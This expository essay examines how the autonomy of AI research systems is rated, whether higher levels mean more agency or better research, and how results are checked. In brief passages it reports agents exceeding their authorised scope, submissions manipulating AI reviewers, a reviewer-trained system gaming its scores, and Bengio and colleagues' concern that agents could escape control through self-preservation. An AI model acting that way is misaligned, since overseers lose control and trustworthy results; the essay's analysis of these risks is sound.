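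Plain κ also counts every disagreement equally, so ratings of Level 2 and Level 3 lower it as much as ratings of Level 0 and Level 5. Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, which suits an ordered scale, but someone has to choose how much credit to give, and that again means deciding how far apart the levels are.

Ding and colleagues appear to be the only ones to have published how often raters agree when using a scale of research autonomy. One coder read the full papers and graded all the systems. A second coder then graded a random sample of ten without seeing the first coder's answers, and the two gave the same autonomy level to only five. They agreed on 60% of labels each for how a system checks novelty and whether its developers disclose how they selected results, and on 90% for what the developers released.

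Ding and colleagues give these as percentages, without correcting for chance. If both coders had used L2, L3 and L4 equally often, chance agreement would be one third and κ would be 0.25. The actual κ could be higher or lower, depending on how often each coder used each level. With only ten systems and five matches, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of agreement also runs from about 19% to 81%.

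The comparison was also uneven because the second coder read only abstracts. An abstract may not mention that a person approved each step, so some mismatches probably reflect missing information rather than a vague scale. Missing information can't explain all of them, though, because the coders agreed most about released material, and Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code or prompts. Ding and colleagues sensibly treat their autonomy levels as coarse labels.

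A better study would give both raters the full papers and many more systems. With 50 systems, an observed agreement of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even a perfect κ would show only that people can apply one scale consistently. Raters using Le Houx's scale could still all put the A-Lab at Level 5 while raters using King's all put it at Level 3.

### When developers grade their own systems

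Developers know their systems best and have the most to gain from a high level. The developers of Claw AI Lab say that it has a closed loop, but Ding and colleagues found that the material they released doesn't show how the system's results feed back into later steps. Ding and colleagues list it at L4 with a mark to show that the level is the developers' claim.

The timing of the scores favoured Airi, the companion system that Presgraves both built and graded. He rated the other five systems on evidence from May 2026 and did not update their scores. In July, he raised one of Airi's scores from 3 to 4 because of features added in June. This lifted its average for idle periods from 3.71 to 3.86, a small change compared with Airi's lead. Anthropic's use of Claude to rate Claude's work carries a similar risk of bias.

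For each score, Presgraves quotes the test the system passed, lists the evidence and explains why he did not award the next level up. A sceptic can therefore dispute one judgement without rejecting the whole assessment.

### Reading autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent's orchestration code, so that assessments rely less on developers' statements. This code is the program around the model that passes its instructions to tools and controls when the agent stops. The scoring covers the agent's impact and human oversight of the agent. They demonstrate the approach on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications.

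Evaluators usually watch an agent at work, which costs money and can be dangerous if the agent is able to do harm. Reading the agent's code avoids both problems and gives every rater the same evidence. For example, if the program must wait for a person before it deletes a file, two raters can find the line that makes it wait. They may still disagree about how much that pause should count, so the scores would need the same test of rater agreement as any other scale.

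The method would suit The AI Scientist because its code is public, so a rater could check whether the program stops for approval between the idea and the manuscript. But the rater could not tell from the code whether the system belongs at L4 or L2, because that depends on what researchers do with the manuscript afterward.

Reading the code would work less well for the A-Lab, because its robot-control software accepts jobs from the planning program and from human researchers through the same interface. A rater would learn from the code that either could order an experiment, but would need the laboratory's records to find out which of them had ordered the 353 experiments in the paper.

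## Whether a higher level means a more agentic system

Readers can misinterpret a system's autonomy level even when raters agree on it. A higher level does not necessarily mean that the system is more agentic, though many readers assume it does. A more agentic system does more to pursue goals by choosing actions over time and adapting them to its environment.

A system's autonomy level and its agency are easy to confuse. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They compared low, medium and high "agency" versions, although they explain that autonomy is the only part of agency they varied. In the low version, a user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the medium version, the user only asks for money, and the system picks the method. In the high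 version, the system also sets the goal. Participants rated the system's causal role higher when it chose the method (80 out of 100, compared with 62 in the low version), but about the same when it also chose the goal (78).

Treating "autonomous" and "agentic" as equivalent does little harm in that experiment, because everything else about the system stays the same. Two real systems can also differ in how complex their goals are, what they can affect and how many kinds of task they can do, so the more autonomous one may be less agentic.

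### An optimiser that runs for weeks

Many self-driving laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which King lists among the common methods. A statistical model predicts the result of every experiment on a list and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A scoring rule then combines each prediction with its uncertainty into a score, and the software runs the experiment with the highest score.

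Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. After a few runs, the model makes the predictions below. The uncertainty is one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the error. The rule adds it to the predicted yield.

| Temperature | Predicted yield (%) | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| 80 °C | 66 | 8 | 74 |
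| 100 °C | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The software tries 80 °C. The predicted yield is higher at 60 °C, but that prediction is fairly certain, whereas the yield at 80 °C could easily be higher than predicted. If the run gives 73%, the model might predict 73 ± 2 at 80 °C and, because nearby temperatures tend to give similar results, raise its prediction for 100 °C to 54 ± 9. The scores for 60, 80 and 100 °C become 72, 75 and 63, so the software stays at 80 °C. If the run had given only 60%, the software would probably have gone back to 60 °C.

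A person decides how much weight the rule gives to uncertainty. If the rule had added less than two-thirds of a standard deviation, the software would have picked 60 °C in the first place. It would have picked 100 °C only if the rule had added more than eight standard deviations.

With machines to carry out the runs and enough supplies, this procedure can continue for weeks without human approval. Its user only has to watch, which makes it L5 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. It would be Level 4 on Tom and colleagues' grid.

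Yet the optimiser has little agency. It pursues a goal and adapts to results, but the goal never changes and it can only pick a temperature from the list. If the stirrer breaks and every yield falls to 30%, the software will fit the model to the low yields as if they reflected the reaction itself and keep picking temperatures, whereas a chemist would check the stirrer. As King points out, a self-driving laboratory can optimise efficiently without forming or testing an explicit hypothesis.

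High autonomy without much agency is also common outside laboratories. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the autonomy of nearly a million actions by customers' AI agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, while moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9. These scores are rough, because Claude saw each action in isolation and some may have been simulated. Still, working alone does not make a program that sends reminders highly agentic.

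### An agent that needs permission

A system can also have considerable agency but little freedom to use it. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on a language model control over part of a chemistry experiment. The agent first drafts limits covering the objective, the measurement method, the samples it may test and how many tests it may run. A researcher must approve these limits and separately switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent then chooses tests and interprets the results, but its requests to the instrument must go through software that checks them against the limits and confirms that the instrument is free.

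In the physical test, the agent looked for the best way to turn a simple compound into an orange dye by oxidation. Chemists reviewed the experiment it proposed and prepared 28 small wells, 24 to test six oxidants at four concentrations each and four as controls. The agent then chose the order in which to analyse the wells on an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and measures the mass of their molecules.

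The test produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The next three gave at most about 8% as much product and were too close to rank. Two of those three had used up nearly all the starting material, so an optimiser that measured only how much of it had reacted could have chosen the wrong oxidant.

The agent did several things that the temperature optimiser could not. It flagged both failed wells as probable sample-transfer errors. In the weakest reactions, it found that the isotope pattern did not fit the dye, concluded that an impurity was adding to the signal, and reported those yields as upper limits. When the software blocked a test because the researcher had not yet approved it, the agent posted a request for the researcher to review. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the dye consistent with the evidence,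 and a sample of the pure compound confirmed it.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main record of the test. Only one of the 12 was a request to run a test before the agent had permission to act, and most of the others were blocked to prevent duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument. This shows that the checks work in ordinary use, but it is little evidence that they would stop an agent that persistently tried to get around them. Nobody tested the emergency stop. The interface also had no way to amend the approved limit of 20 tests, so when the researcher decided that the agent should test every well, the new limit of 30 went straight into the record without formal approval.

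This agent's autonomy was not low, because the researcher approved a whole series of tests at once and the agent didn't need permission for each one. During one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without receiving any messages from the researcher. The best example of low autonomy is the same agent before the researcher switched on its permission to act, when it could analyse data and make plans but had to ask before testing a well.

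A laboratory could leave the agent unchanged but require human approval for every test. The agent would still be able to recognise an impurity or a failed transfer, but its autonomy level would drop. King notes that people may closely supervise a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons, so a low level can reflect the laboratory's caution more than any limitation of the agent.

Greater agency doesn't necessarily make an agent better at choosing experiments. The researcher had asked for every well to be tested, so Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tested the agent's choices separately, using a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for whichever well the agent picked. The agent typically found the best well at about its seventh test, against an average of 14.5 for random choice. It identified the best well in every simulation that allowed eight or more tests. But when it could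 test all 28 wells, it worked through them in order and didn't reach the best one until its 21st test. The comparison did not include Bayesian optimisation, which might have done as well or better with much simpler software.

### A scientist that only answers questions

Some systems contribute a great deal to science with very little autonomy or agency. AlphaFold's developers have made predicted structures available for more than 200 million proteins. But such a predictor stops once it returns an answer, and, as King explains, people give it its problem, training data, input and output format, and measure of success.

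Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to extend this way of working to science as a whole. They worry that highly capable AI agents could escape human control, because preserving itself and gaining power would help an agent pursue almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data and estimate how likely each is. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

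Such a system could suggest hypotheses simply by listing its most probable theories. It could help design experiments by calculating what each theory predicts. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to the theory that sulphur is poisoning a catalyst and 40% to the theory that heat is damaging it. A chemist asks whether to run the reaction with sulphur-free gas or to weigh the catalyst. With sulphur-free gas, the catalyst has a 90% chance of surviving if the sulphur theory is right and a 10% chance if the heat theory is right. If it survives, the probability of the sulphur theory rises to

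(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

If the catalyst fails, the same calculation gives 14%. If both theories predict the same weight, weighing the catalyst would leave the probability at 60%, so the gas experiment is more informative. The system has recommended an experiment by answering a question about probabilities, and it has no goal that depends on whether the chemist runs it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent a system from developing goals by accident. Developers would use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on how the system's answers affect the world. Users could also ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist. Without such measures, a forecast that a candidate will win an election might help the candidate win, and a system could become more accurate by causing the events it predicts.

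The main difficulty is that a user can turn a question-answering system into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The user asks how to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The system is unchanged, but the system and the loop together now choose actions over time and adapt them to the environment. Osmond and Jego similarly define an agent by the loop that its developers build around a model.

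Bengio and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of misuse, which they would address with technical safeguards, security and law. But laboratories have an innocent reason to build the same loop. If a chemist spends every day asking the Scientist AI for the most informative experiment and passing the answer to a robot, someone will soon connect the AI directly to the robot. Having the AI make its predictions about an imaginary world would not prevent this, because the robot could still act on them.

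How much agency the loop creates depends on what the user asks and what actions the system can take. If it can only choose between two tests of a catalyst, the result is much like the temperature optimiser. If the user asks how to cure a disease and gives the system a budget and internet access, the result could be a powerful agent. A Scientist AI would therefore be non-agentic only in some arrangements, much as an agent's autonomy depends on the settings its user chooses. The objection does not refute the claim that a system can propose hypotheses and experiments without pursuing goals of its own.

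### Profiles of the three cases

The table below grades these systems on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not grade the systems themselves, so another rater might choose different grades. The Scientist AI is graded as if it works as planned.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature optimiser with machines | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
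| Laboratory agent, whole series approved | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Laboratory agent, each test approved | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaFold | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scientist AI without a loop | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The optimiser has the highest autonomy, but most people would probably call the laboratory agent more agentic. Even when a person approves each test, the laboratory agent pursues more complex goals and can do a wider range of tasks.

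Requiring approval for each test also lowers the agent's efficacy, because the agent can then affect the physical world only through a person. Bengio and colleagues say that agency depends on a system's intelligence, how directed it is towards goals, and its "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. A person with complete paralysis, for example, may be highly intelligent and have strong goals but be unable to act on the world. Approvals restrict the laboratory agent's affordances but leave its intelligence much as it was, so they make it less agentic without making it as simple as an optimiser.

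The Scientist AI would be the most general system in the table, but it would have no goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something without a goal is not an agent. Adding up the four grades would therefore be misleading, because AlphaFold and the Scientist AI would get some credit for agency from the other three dimensions despite having no goals.

### Where autonomy and agency rise together

Near the top of some scales, a higher level is much stronger evidence of a more agentic system. King's Levels 4 and 5 require a system to choose its own questions and sustain a research programme, so the optimiser can't reach them by running for longer. According to King, a system would have to change how it represents a problem, invent new kinds of experiment, recognise when an instrument isn't good enough, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, none of which the optimiser with the broken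 stirrer can do.

These abilities are close to what researchers mean by agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give their highest grade for goal complexity to systems that create their own goals and interpret vague ones. Any system that met King's definition of Level 5 would therefore also be highly agentic.

However, this follows from how King wrote his definitions. It doesn't apply to a scale based on what the user can do, where the optimiser already gets the top level. The reverse doesn't hold either, because a highly agentic system can have a low level if its user supervises it closely. Nobody can yet check the link against real systems, because King knows of none with the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

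Further down the scale, the little evidence available is mixed. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded, four pairs differ in both autonomy and goal complexity, and in three of those the more autonomous system also has the more complex goals. Four pairs differ in both autonomy and generality, but the more autonomous system is also the more general one in only one pair. Four hand-picked systems can't establish a trend, but they suggest that autonomy may be a better guide to some parts of agency than to others.

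### Permitted and exercised autonomy

An agent's level may also refer to what its user allows it to do (permitted autonomy) or to what it actually does (exercised autonomy). Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its programming agent, gives some idea of how far the two can differ.

By default, Claude Code's users must approve each action, but they can let it work without asking. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users thus permitted more autonomy, but they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users, instead of approving each step, watch and step in when needed.

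Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent that recognises an ambiguous request and asks about it is adapting to its situation, so stopping to ask can be a sign of agency even though it reduces the autonomy the agent exercises. The temperature optimiser looks more autonomous because it never asks questions.

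To measure exercised autonomy, Anthropic recorded how long Claude worked in each turn before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. It argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang".

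The gap is plausible, but these figures can't show how large it is. Anthropic acknowledges that a better model may finish the same job sooner, which would shorten its turns. It also mentions METR's estimate that one of Anthropic's models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Those five hours are human working time, so Anthropic warns against comparing them directly with the time Claude spends working.

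An agent can also exercise more autonomy than it is permitted, as some did in 2026 when they exceeded their authorised scope. A level based on permission settings would be too low for such an agent, and too high for one that has full permission but stops every few minutes to ask.

### Measuring goal-directedness

If autonomy levels are a poor guide to agency, it might be better to measure agency directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of one part of it. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG compares predictions that assume a goal with predictions that assume the system acts at random.

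For a single decision among *n* options, the measure is the highest possible average of

log *p* − log(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the probability that a model of a goal-seeking system assigned to the option the real system chose. The model can be set anywhere from always picking the best option for the goal, through picking at random, to always picking the worst. The measure uses the setting that best predicts the real choices, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

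MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 80%. The model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

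The measure is also 0 for any goal the system can't affect. For example, a program that forecasts sunshine is not goal-directed towards sunshine, however accurate its forecasts are.

The temperature optimiser shows how much the score depends on the goal that a rater assumes. If the goal is the highest expected yield on the next run, the software made the second-best choice: the predicted yields were 70, 66 and 50, and it chose 80 °C, with a predicted yield of 66. The best-fitting model of an imperfect yield-seeker gives that choice a probability of at most about 38%, compared with 33% for random choice. The score is therefore log(0.377 ÷ 0.333), or 0.12, out of a possible log 3, or 1.10. But the software gave up some expected yield to learn more about 80 °C, which could lead to higher yields in later runs. A rater who took the goal to be the best yield over the whole series of runs might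 find it much more goal-directed.

If the rater doesn't know the goal, the method can search many possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's choices. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a simulated 4-by-10 grid where a program had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. The program's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random.

Applying this to a research agent would be much harder. The rater must run different strategies in the agent's environment, which is easy on a grid but expensive in a laboratory. The simulated instrument that Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues built would be a good place to start, because it returns the stored data for any well at almost no cost. The calculation may also become impractical with many variables.

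The rater must also choose which outcomes to consider. If the rater considers enough possible goals, any predictable system can look perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model by the text it writes would be of little use. If the rater leaves out the outcome that matters, a strongly goal-directed system may get a low score. Scores can also change when the system moves to a new setting. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a rater can't directly compare an agent that makes three choices with one that makes three hundred.

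Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness would not settle which of two systems is more agentic. An optimiser that pursues one simple goal flawlessly could score higher than an agent that pursues several difficult ones. The measure would also miss a goal that an agent has but can't get approval to pursue. If a researcher refused every test the laboratory agent proposed, its proposals would have no effect on which wells the instrument measured, and the agent would score 0 for finding the best one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system lacks it. They suggest that researchers might eventually find a system's goals by examining the inner workings of its neural network, but in 2024 they considered such methods too immature to replace measurements of behaviour.

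## Whether a higher level means better research

A system can work with great autonomy and still do poor research. King warns that a Level 3 system on his scale may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results, because the levels measure only how much people intervene. Besides capability and scientific significance, he wants researchers to report four other qualities separately from autonomy:

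- generality, or the range of fields and forms of knowledge it can work with;
- scale, or how many hypotheses, agents, experiments and laboratories it coordinates;
- reliability, or how often it makes errors and how serious they are;
- risk, or what could happen if it failed or someone misused it.

King's robot Adam illustrates the first half of the warning. He calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. But it worked only within a narrow, highly structured part of yeast biology, which would put it at about Level 3. The second half is harder to test because no Level 5 system exists, but current systems take many research steps alone, and researchers have begun to examine the results.

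### What outsiders can check

Nobody can judge a result without some way to check it. Ding and colleagues audited what the developers of research agents disclose. They searched databases for work published between 2023 and June 2026, and added a few older or related systems for comparison. After screening 125 records, they kept 35 works and read 26 of them in full. Two of the 26 were papers about such systems. They called the other 24 systems "runnable", though they did not try to run the released code.

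| What developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where people take part | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the results they reported | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or records of runs | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking that results are new | 9 (38%) |

Random seeds fix the chance elements in a program so someone else can repeat a run. The selection policy matters because a developer can run a system many times and report only the best result. If each paper has a 5% chance of impressing a reviewer by luck, a developer who generates 20 papers has a 64% chance of impressing a reviewer with at least one.

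Nine of the 24 systems reached L4 on Ding and colleagues' scale, but only CAMEO had an external check in its loop. Seven others relied on internal signals such as a benchmark score, and Claw AI Lab had only its developers' claim to go on. An L4 rating is therefore very weak evidence that a system's results are right.

The audit measures disclosure, not quality, so a developer that discloses little may still have an excellent system. But how promising a system looks is a poor substitute for checking it. Ding and colleagues describe two studies by Si and colleagues on research ideas. In the first, experts rated ideas from an AI agent as more novel than ideas from other experts. In the second, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and high novelty ratings were a weak guide to which ideas worked.

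### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the quality of whole projects. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

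One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra computing power for experiments and web access. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable papers. This left so little for a user to do that the agents were close to L5 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale.

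The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated the failures as conclusive. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that nothing inside the model could reveal the change in the data. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "huge leap" from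 a few failed attempts. The authors also found the papers hard to read, with few original ideas.

A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. They also received criticism from an AI reviewer built into the set-up, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues raised later. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results.

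Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own software, to see whether the model or its software had caused the earlier problems. This agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions can't show how often agents fail. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the main objections to the papers, such as that they drew a general conclusion from a handful of failures, don't depend on which method a grader prefers. The study is good evidence that an agent can work almost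 alone for six days and produce a bad paper.

### The argument that the design is wrong

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trace the failures of AI scientists in the natural sciences to how developers build these systems. They think the systems already work well as "co-scientists", which do part of the research while people keep at least one job, such as choosing the problem or interpreting the results. Their running example is the search for a solid material that carries lithium ions well enough to use in a battery.

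AI tools need something to measure, so they draw researchers towards questions with plenty of data and a clear score. In the battery example, a program can optimise how well a material conducts ions, while the main obstacle may be that no factory can make the material cheaply. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The comparison can't rule out that productive scientists were quicker to adopt AI.

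The published record also leaves out much of what scientists know. Papers seldom report the unwritten knowledge that helps a chemist recognize when a curve looks wrong. They also seldom report failed experiments, but these can be useful. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model that had learned from unpublished failures chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. They propose a public register where AI systems would record each hypothesis before testing it, so that failures would be on record too.

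Their next concern is that developers train language models to give answers people like, which may pull the models towards the consensus. Bisht and colleagues looked for this by asking 12 models from four developers for new hypotheses that would extend 102 papers in materials science and biology. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. A laboratory that consults several AI systems may therefore get less variety than it expects. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since models that learned from the same literature might agree without any training on people's preferences.

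Bisht and colleagues argue that most scientific benchmarks reward a single correct answer and so can't show whether a system revises its beliefs when evidence contradicts them. They cite tests by Ríos-García and colleagues, which covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

### Does human help improve the work?

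Bisht and colleagues also say that the best work in a "controlled study" came from collaboration between people and AI, and that quality fell under full automation. Their source is less conclusive. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report on a conference they organised for papers with an AI system as first author. Authors stated how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: hypothesis, experiment, analysis and writing. The conference received 253 complete papers and accepted 48.

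The table combines the reported shares with approximate acceptance rates calculated from them.

| AI's part in the work | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% | 12% |
| At least half at every stage, but under 95% at one or more | 33.4% | 40.4% | 23% |
| Mostly human at one or more stages | 43.3% | 44.7% | 20% |

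Fully automated papers did worst, but papers in the middle row did at least as well as those in which people did most of the work at some stage. At face value, this suggests that some human involvement helps, but not that more is always better. Even the finding that fully automated papers did worst is uncertain, because only about seven were accepted and a gap this large between them and the rest would appear by chance more than one time in ten.

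The study was observational, not controlled, because nobody assigned papers to receive more or less human help. Authors who put in more effort may have picked better questions, and all authors reported their own share of the work. Acceptance is also a rough measure of quality, because three language models scored all the papers and human experts saw only the 79 with the highest scores.

Other evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the matter. *Cocoa* (2024), which presents a tool for planning research with an AI agent, cites a finding that even systems built to do everything alone produced much better work with people involved at each stage, though those systems are now old. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes a project on starlight in which people set the problem, supplied the data and approved the training of the model. When an agent's analysis found that the model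 responded oddly to magnesium, human reviewers approved disclosing this. The team estimated that the analysis and first draft took under a week, but it didn't measure how much of that was human effort or how long people would have needed without the agents.

### The case that the gap will close

Much of this evidence can also support the expectation that AI scientists will improve. Kirgis and colleagues first tried Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning switched off, and those papers were too poor to send to the original authors. The sceptics among their collaborators were also wrong about engineering. Researchers who now say that agents lack judgement may be describing only this year's models, just as earlier critics were describing models that couldn't keep a program running.

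Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and critics, might also help. Bisht and colleagues doubt it, because Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolding accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in agents' success, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability. But the model's larger share is a better reason for optimism, since developers keep improving the models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

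Bisht and colleagues reply that a larger model trained on the same successes still won't learn what it could have learned from failed experiments. This argument is persuasive for laboratory chemistry, where each failure uses up time and materials, but weaker for research done on computers, where an agent can produce thousands of failures overnight and learn from them.

Optimists' best hope is an inexpensive AI reviewer that can reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could use its verdicts to train better AI scientists. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by the developers of The AI Scientist, compares an automated reviewer with human decisions at ICLR, another leading AI conference, and concludes that such reviewers can give feedback in line with the average expert's opinion.

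Average expert opinion is an unreliable standard. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An automated reviewer could match such decisions well without identifying which papers were correct.

AI reviewers also have weaknesses. At Agents4Science, Google's Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking", while a human expert suspected that it left out unfavourable results. Two other submissions contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers. A system trained to get high scores from such a reviewer might learn to write what it favours instead of doing better research. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment correctly rejected both papers, but they can't tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected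 any paper.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Autonomous systems have had their clearest successes in mathematics. Aletheia solved several Erdős problems in 2026 without essential human help, and mathematicians checked the solutions. Bisht and colleagues doubt claims of autonomy in the natural sciences but don't dispute them in fields like mathematics, because a proof assistant confirms a proof or reports the error within seconds.

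Suppose an agent wants to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. It writes the numbers as 2*m* + 1 and 2*n* + 1, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. Their sum is

(2*m* + 1) + (2*n* + 1) = 2(*m* + *n* + 1)

which is even because it is twice a whole number. If the agent had written 2(*m* + *n*) on the right, the proof assistant would have rejected that line, because the two sides differ by 2. The agent could correct the line and try again at once. It could repeat this thousands of times without a mathematician reading a word, and it could not talk the proof assistant into accepting a bad step.

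An AI agent working in chemistry cannot check its results quickly and directly. According to Bisht and colleagues, a standard calculation of whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Making the material can take months, and someone must then interpret the measurements. Critics challenged the A-Lab's claims over this interpretation.

Some other problems, like those in mathematics, have a fast, independent check. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and a separate evaluator runs them and keeps the ones that score well. FunSearch has produced mathematical advances. However, a score is a weaker check than a proof, because a program can score well by exploiting a flaw in the test.

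Even a proof assistant checks only that a proof establishes the given statement, not whether that statement is the intended one or whether it matters. It would have accepted the 50 Aletheia solutions based on misreadings of Erdős's questions if the agent had written them formally.

### When removing people saves work

In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a two-year plan for connecting automated laboratories, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue that the hard part is now verifying possible discoveries rather than producing them. They know of no system that has made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without people. The systems that reason most independently need people to run the experiments, the most independent laboratories have had their claims of novelty contested, and the systems that complete the whole research cycle do so only on computers.

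Whether removing people saves work therefore depends on the cost of checking. If a fraction *p* of a system's results are good, and a person needs *h* hours to check each one, every good result costs

*h* ÷ *p*

hours of checking. For Aletheia's solutions to the Erdős problems, *p* was 13/200. If each solution took three hours to check, a number chosen for illustration, the cost would be 3 ÷ (13/200), or about 46 hours per success. If a proof assistant had first removed the 137 flawed solutions, people would have had only 63 to read, at about 15 hours per success. For a mathematician who could solve such a problem alone in 30 hours, Aletheia would waste time without the proof assistant and save time with it, provided that it could write its solutions in a form the proof assistant accepts.

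The check must also be reliable. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 50 are true. A quick check that passes every true claim and a tenth of the false ones lets through 50 true claims and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of the claims that pass are wrong, so someone still has to separate the true claims from the false ones.

The overnight machine meets both conditions. Its detector measures the brightness of each mixture in moments, and a faulty reading wastes one experiment, so the chemist loses little by going home. At a shared X-ray facility, a wrong command could wreck equipment before anyone checked the command, which is partly why Le Houx would stop at Level 3 or 4 there.

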